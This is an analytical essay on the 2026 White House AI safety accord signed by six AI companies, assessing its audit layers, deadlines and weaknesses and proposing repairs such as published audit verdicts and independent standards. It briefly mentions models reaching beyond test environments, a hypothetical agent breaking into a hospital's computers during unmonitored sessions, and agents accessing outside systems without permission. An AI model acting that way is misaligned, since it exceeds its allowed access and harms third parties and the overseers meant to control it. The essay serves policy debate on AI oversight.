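Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but the agreement sets no penalty for missing the date or failing the audit. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed by then that their models had reached beyond test environments. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

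### What the companies promised

The accord fills one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company should have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
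2. an internal team that makes sure these controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

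The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met with the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates.

| Layer | What the companies agreed in December | What would clearly break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce how they will implement them by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Announcing nothing, or having no standards |
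| Internal team | Form it by 31 December | Having no team |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December | Hiring nobody |
| Board committee | "Aim to" have it meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord | Never creating one; a missed date would not, since the companies only aim to meet it |

One critic thinks the accord contains hardly any promise. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated agreements for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the US for security risks, objects that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words, the official argues, because nobody can show that a company has violated them. That is a fair criticism of the sentence, but the signatories also wrote that "each of our companies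 are committed to doing this", which is a loose promise. Since December, parts of that promise have been specific enough for a company to violate.

The new deadlines are mostly for putting things in place. A company must have an auditor by New Year, but the accord sets no date for the first audit and doesn't require it before any particular release. By the deadline for internal controls, companies have agreed only to announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing" them, according to the White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They will also hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for what the auditors will examine.

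The phrase "operating as intended" is a bigger problem, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company intends to monitor 5% of its AI agents' sessions and does so. An auditor would have to report that the control was operating as intended, even if an agent broke into a hospital's computers during one of the unmonitored sessions. Certification under Responsible Care had much the same limit.

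The auditor's job description has also changed. In the accord, the auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls, which is a form of external verification. In the December statement, the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety". A company could argue that a firm that tests its models, but never looks at its monitoring logs, satisfies this wording.

The accord has no amendment procedure. Officials and companies added the dates at a meeting and could presumably move them at another, and no outsider has to consent.

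### The accord against the eleven tests

The answers differ so much between the board committee and everyone else that they need separate columns.

| Test | The board committee | The public and government |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Partly: it gets every report, but the company can limit what the auditor examines | No: the companies need only announce their plans |
| Timely | Unclear: there is no date for an audit | No |
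| Checkable | Partly: the auditor can check, but has no guaranteed access to evidence | No |
| Open to the forum | Yes | No |
| Right to ask | Yes | None under the accord |
| Competence | Not specified | Varies by agency |
| Independence | Promised but not defined | Usually good |
| Duty to judge | Yes: it must see that problems are fixed | None |
| Likely | Possibly: directors can order changes | Only if bad news gets out |
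| Large enough | Unclear: no rule delays a release during repairs | Doubtful |
| Outside the company's control | No | Partly: the company can publish little |

As a promise of internal oversight, the accord is better than its critics say. Anthropic's policy lets its board receive a risk report without forming a view on it, whereas a committee under the accord must make sure the company fixes the problems identified. But the committee is part of the company, and at Meta its members would answer to Mark Zuckerberg as the controlling shareholder.

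The auditor's report goes to this committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish it, summarise it or name the auditor. New York's law may fill part of this gap from 1 January by requiring some signatories to explain their new arrangements shortly after making them.

The task force is the nearest thing to an outside forum. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and two other senior officials. Trump announced the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It can invite the companies to meetings, but the accord doesn't entitle it to see audits or require it to rule on whether the companies complied. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee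 to oversee AI safety, but didn't say who would sit on it or how it would work.

As National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes, the accord imposes no penalties on companies that ignore it and designates no agency to supervise compliance. A company that falsely announced a clean audit could be sued for misleading the public, but one that hired no auditor and made no claims about it would risk little more than embarrassment. Rost's "failing" rating for the earlier voluntary commitments would also apply to the accord.

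### The case for the accord and the case against

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg thought the layers of audits should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. Dario Amodei, who had been calling for slower development, told reporters only that it was "a start".

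A better argument than any of these is that the accord established the principle of outside assessment, which the administration had resisted. Sacks had earlier dismissed such assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. A president hostile to AI regulation has now endorsed them, and so have companies that had promised very different amounts of outside scrutiny. The accord also works faster than legislation, since the six companies should have auditors at least a year before Illinois begins requiring audits in 2028. And because it prescribes no technical safeguards, it won't become obsolete when the technology changes.

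*Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article from AI Central, counts 308 words in the accord and argues that every signatory already does what they describe. That seems too sweeping, since xAI's latest framework doesn't have an outsider judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The article's stronger point is that Anthropic and OpenAI spent September publicly asking for binding federal oversight and then signed something weaker. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster".

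The former CFIUS official mainly objects that the accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing more powerful systems. Supporters could answer that an informed board will restrain a company even without penalties, because directors don't want a disaster either. Board oversight may work when a problem is cheap to fix, but it is a weaker safeguard when the company would have to delay a profitable model.

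The accord is therefore worth having, but mainly as a framework that others could complete. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

### Publishing the auditor's conclusion

The easiest repair is to publish the verdict. Financial auditors already publish theirs without disclosing the company's ledgers. They choose from four standard conclusions, which would adapt easily to AI.

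| Conclusion in accounting | What it could mean for an AI company's controls |
|---|---|
| Unqualified | The controls examined met the standard |
| Qualified | They met it, apart from named exceptions |
| Adverse | They did not meet it |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to judge |

The disclaimer would be particularly useful because it would show the public that a company had withheld important evidence, even if the auditor could not describe what was missing.

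The main danger is that a narrow audit reassures people about things nobody examined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. For example, an auditor hired in 2025 to check only Anthropic's public products might truthfully have reported that its filters worked and missed that they were off on the contractor platforms.

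The published conclusion should therefore name the systems and risks the auditor left out, as well as those it covered. But an auditor cannot list a system it does not know about. An executive could sign a statement that the company has given the auditor a complete list of its systems, and would be answerable if the statement were false. Signing would not reveal a system the company had honestly overlooked, though compiling the list might.

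Security is rarely a reason to withhold an "adverse" verdict, although companies can also object that publishing weaknesses helps attackers. Where even the verdict would point attackers to a weakness, the auditor could delay publishing it for a fixed period and give the full report to a government agency immediately. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has secure computing facilities, classified intelligence and expertise in defending against weapons, none of which a private company can replicate.

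Reporting to the government isn't a substitute for publishing, because officials can be secretive too. In August the administration declined to publish the framework it uses in a separate voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models. Congresswoman Lori Trahan responded that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In September a coalition asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

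### Choosing and paying the auditor

Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor and can presumably replace one that finds too many problems. Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could review controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but she also wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships and submit to independent quality review, requirements that would apply to her own company.

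The experiment in Gujarat suggests going further by having the companies pay into a common fund and someone else assign the auditors. For instance, an independent body could propose three auditors, and the company could reject one without giving a reason. This would protect the company from an auditor with a grudge or close ties to a rival, without letting it choose the friendliest.

The practical objection is that few people can do the work. Desai says that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to test a company's controls and evidence. Neither group, in Desai's view, is automatically qualified to assess everything. Mixed teams would help, and an accounting body and an AI certifier have already joined to offer an examination of a company's controls along with technical tests of its AI agents, which they repeat every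 quarter.

Deciding who should do the assigning is harder. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials have been suspicious of the groups best suited to review frontier models because of those groups' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. If the White House controlled the list, it might exclude the most competent evaluators, and a later administration might exclude different ones. The assigning body should therefore have its own funding and fixed terms for its members. States could also help. Crowell & Moring report that California enacted laws in October creating a process to validate AI auditors. That process could supply a list of auditors that no single company or president had drawn up.

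### Writing the standards

In the United States, a company prepares its financial accounts under rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit. An audit firm checks whether the company followed the rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish the company if it did not. Under the accord, the AI companies operate the controls, write the standards and choose the auditors, and nobody can punish a company that breaks the standards.

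The accounting board is one possible model for taking the second job away from the companies without giving it to Congress. Its members must give up their previous employment, and its money comes mainly from mandatory fees on listed companies. An AI equivalent could include security specialists, evaluators and public representatives, with a minority of members from the developers. It might also solve a legal problem. Crowell & Moring warn that regular meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

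Industry can still influence a body that is formally independent. In 1994, after fierce lobbying by companies and senators, the accounting board abandoned a plan to make companies count employees' stock options as an expense. It did not require this until 2004. AI developers have at least as much money to spend on lobbying, and they employ many of the people who understand the subject.

Many people also think it is too early for standards. Commenting on OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that obligations such as third-party audits are "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The December deadlines seem open to the same criticism, since the auditors come before the standards. The closest existing frameworks don't provide those standards either. COSO (2026), which publishes a widely used framework for companies' internal controls, adapted it to generative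 AI in February. But its guidance is for companies that use AI to reconcile accounts or support decisions, not for developers whose models might help somebody make a weapon.

This objection holds for tests of whether a model is safe, but auditors can already settle easier questions from a company's records. A standards body could begin with those questions and label everything else provisional. It should also require auditors to state plainly that they have not assessed whether the model is safe. Otherwise, a clean audit would encourage people to assume that it is.

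### Licensed private regulators

The idea behind licensed assessors like those in the FRONTIER Act goes further when applied in full. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version regulatory markets. It has three steps:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve them.
2. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice, and must follow that regulator's rules.
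3. The government watches the results and takes away the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Private regulators would compete for clients by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to reach the required outcome. Legislators would not have to write technical rules, which addresses the worry that they cannot keep up with the technology. A private regulator could also tell its client to fix a problem, whereas an ordinary auditor can only report it.

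Competition could also have the opposite effect, since the easiest way to attract a client is to ask less of it. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing the licence to prevent this. That threat is weak in frontier AI because there are few clients. If six developers were divided equally among three regulators, a regulator that lost one developer would lose half its business. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would leave two of the country's largest AI companies without a regulator.

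The outcomes are hard to define too. A government can't wait for an epidemic to learn that a regulator was lax, so it would need to measure something more frequent, such as how often a company's agents access outside systems without permission. Even that figure depends on how hard the company looks for such incidents. The proposal would therefore work better once there were reliable reporting and a larger pool of auditors. For the next year or two, it seems a poor replacement for simpler repairs.

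### Answering a bad finding

Under the accord, the board committee is to ensure that the company fixes any problem, but nobody outside learns what the company did. A duty to reply would help, and coroners' reports in England and Wales are a good precedent. When a coroner believes that someone could act to prevent future deaths, the coroner must write to that person or organisation. The recipient, which may be a private company, has 56 days to say what it will do or explain why it will do nothing. The coroner can't order any particular change.

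An AI company could have 30 days to reply publicly to an adverse or qualified conclusion. If the conclusion concerned an unreleased model, the company should reply before releasing it.

Companies may respond with boilerplate, such as a promise to "continue to strengthen our processes". The auditor could discourage this by adding a sentence on whether the reply addresses the finding. A specific reply would also be a statement of fact, so a regulator could sue if it were false.

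### Legal force

Companies can decline any of these repairs as long as the accord is voluntary. Mackenzie Arnold, a director at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, said in a statement published by the institute that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reporting with the ability to investigate serious incidents.

AI Central objects that turning the accord into law would let six large companies write rules they already satisfy, while smaller developers would have to pay to build the same committees and teams from nothing. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who helps lead the task force, has also described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. This is a serious objection to copying the accord into law as it stands, but a law can exempt small developers from most of its duties, as California's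 does. The repairs would also burden the signatories, who would lose control over who audits them and what the public learns.

Congress could require an audit, a published conclusion and a reply by law, and leave the technical standards to a body that can revise them every few months. That would address a possible objection from the accord's supporters, that a law would lock in immature standards. The FRONTIER Act, the bill that would license outside assessors, already contains many of the accord's ideas, including internal risk management and independent evaluation.

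The six companies could give their promise some legal force without waiting for Congress. A signatory covered by California's SB 53 could copy the accord's third layer into its published framework, with a date for the first audit and a promise to publish the conclusion. The state could then enforce those commitments. A company's lawyers would probably advise against this because the commitments would become enforceable, which is also why it would be useful. The board committees are due to review compliance by 31 January, which would be a good time to ask each company whether it is willing to do this.
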